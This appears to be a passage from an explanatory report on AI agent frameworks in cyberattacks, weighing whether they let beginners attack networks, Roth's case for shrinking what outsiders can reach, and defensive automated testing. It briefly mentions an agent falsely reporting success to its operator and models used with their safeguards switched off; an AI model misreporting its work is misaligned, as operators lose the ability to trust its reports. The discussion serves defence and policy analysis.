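A framework can do some work that used to take training, such as scanning a network and correcting a failed command. The operator still has to install it, connect a model, notice when an agent falsely reports success, and turn the stolen data into money without getting caught. A beginner may get into a company's network and not know what to do next, but can still harm the company by selling the access to someone who does.

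Better models will probably reduce the skill required. At Zero Energy the models needed only a goal, though with their safeguards switched off.

Researchers could measure the effect by having beginners and professional testers attack the same target with the same framework, while other beginners attack it with ordinary tools. If the beginners with the framework did far better than those without it, the framework would have lowered the barrier. Expertise would still matter if the professionals did far better than the beginners who had the framework.

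For now, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the FBI's. AI lets people with limited skill do work that used to require more skill, especially against poorly protected targets. The best-documented ARTEX campaigns show experienced operators using AI to do more. But published cases may underrepresent beginners, since a theft from a small shop is less likely to attract a detailed investigation than an attack on a foreign ministry.

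### Roth's case for defensive minimalism

Florian Roth argues, as Zorz reports it, that cheap agents can give everyone the close attention that skilled attackers once saved for valuable targets. A small firm's unusual, home-made ordering system used to be fairly safe even if it was badly written, because no scanner recognised it and no expert had a reason to look at it. An agent can now study that system cheaply. Roth concludes that being obscure or unusual no longer offers protection, so he wants organisations to reduce what outsiders can reach.

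A simple calculation shows why cost matters so much. An attacker gains on average from examining an organisation when:

chance of getting in × value of what is there > cost of looking

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success against each target. If a skilled person's time costs $1,000 per target, only organisations with more than $50,000 worth of data or access are worth attacking. If an agent can do the same work for $10, the threshold falls to $500. These figures are invented, but any large fall in the cost per target makes many smaller organisations worth attacking.

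Henry (2026) makes a similar argument about household devices in *Relative Deterrence*. A lock on a shed stops a lazy thief because another shed nearby has no lock. The lock helps only while the thief has to choose between sheds, and cheap AI agents may not have to choose between devices.

The Cairn attack on the East Asian university best supports Roth's view, because few human intruders would have thought the university's medical imaging program worth studying.

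However, only part of an attack now takes little effort. VAPOR PANDA may have broken into about 140 organisations, but CrowdStrike confirmed later activity at only nine. Somebody still has to decide which victims to pursue, read what the agents find or negotiate a ransom. An obscure organisation may therefore be more likely than before to suffer a break-in, but still unlikely to suffer a serious loss. But an intruder can leave a way back in and return months later, or sell that access.

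Organisations also can't remove what they need. ConnectWise's customers, for example, needed a backup service that could read their data. They could have limited its other permissions, but losing the credentials that gave it access would still have been unsafe.

Small organisations may also not know what they can do without. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). His example is an emergency, but removing something permanently requires the same knowledge. This is a reason to make an inventory in advance, and perhaps for governments to help pay for it, as Thomas and others suggest they do for monitoring and regional response teams.

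Defenders can also use AI to check many systems with little human effort. The FBI recommends automated testing to find routes to administrator access before attackers do, and an owner can give a testing agent a list of systems that an outsider would have to discover. But the owner still has to fix what the agent finds. If it reports 40 forgotten applications, a firm with two technicians may take months to repair them all, while switching off the ones nobody uses could take an afternoon.
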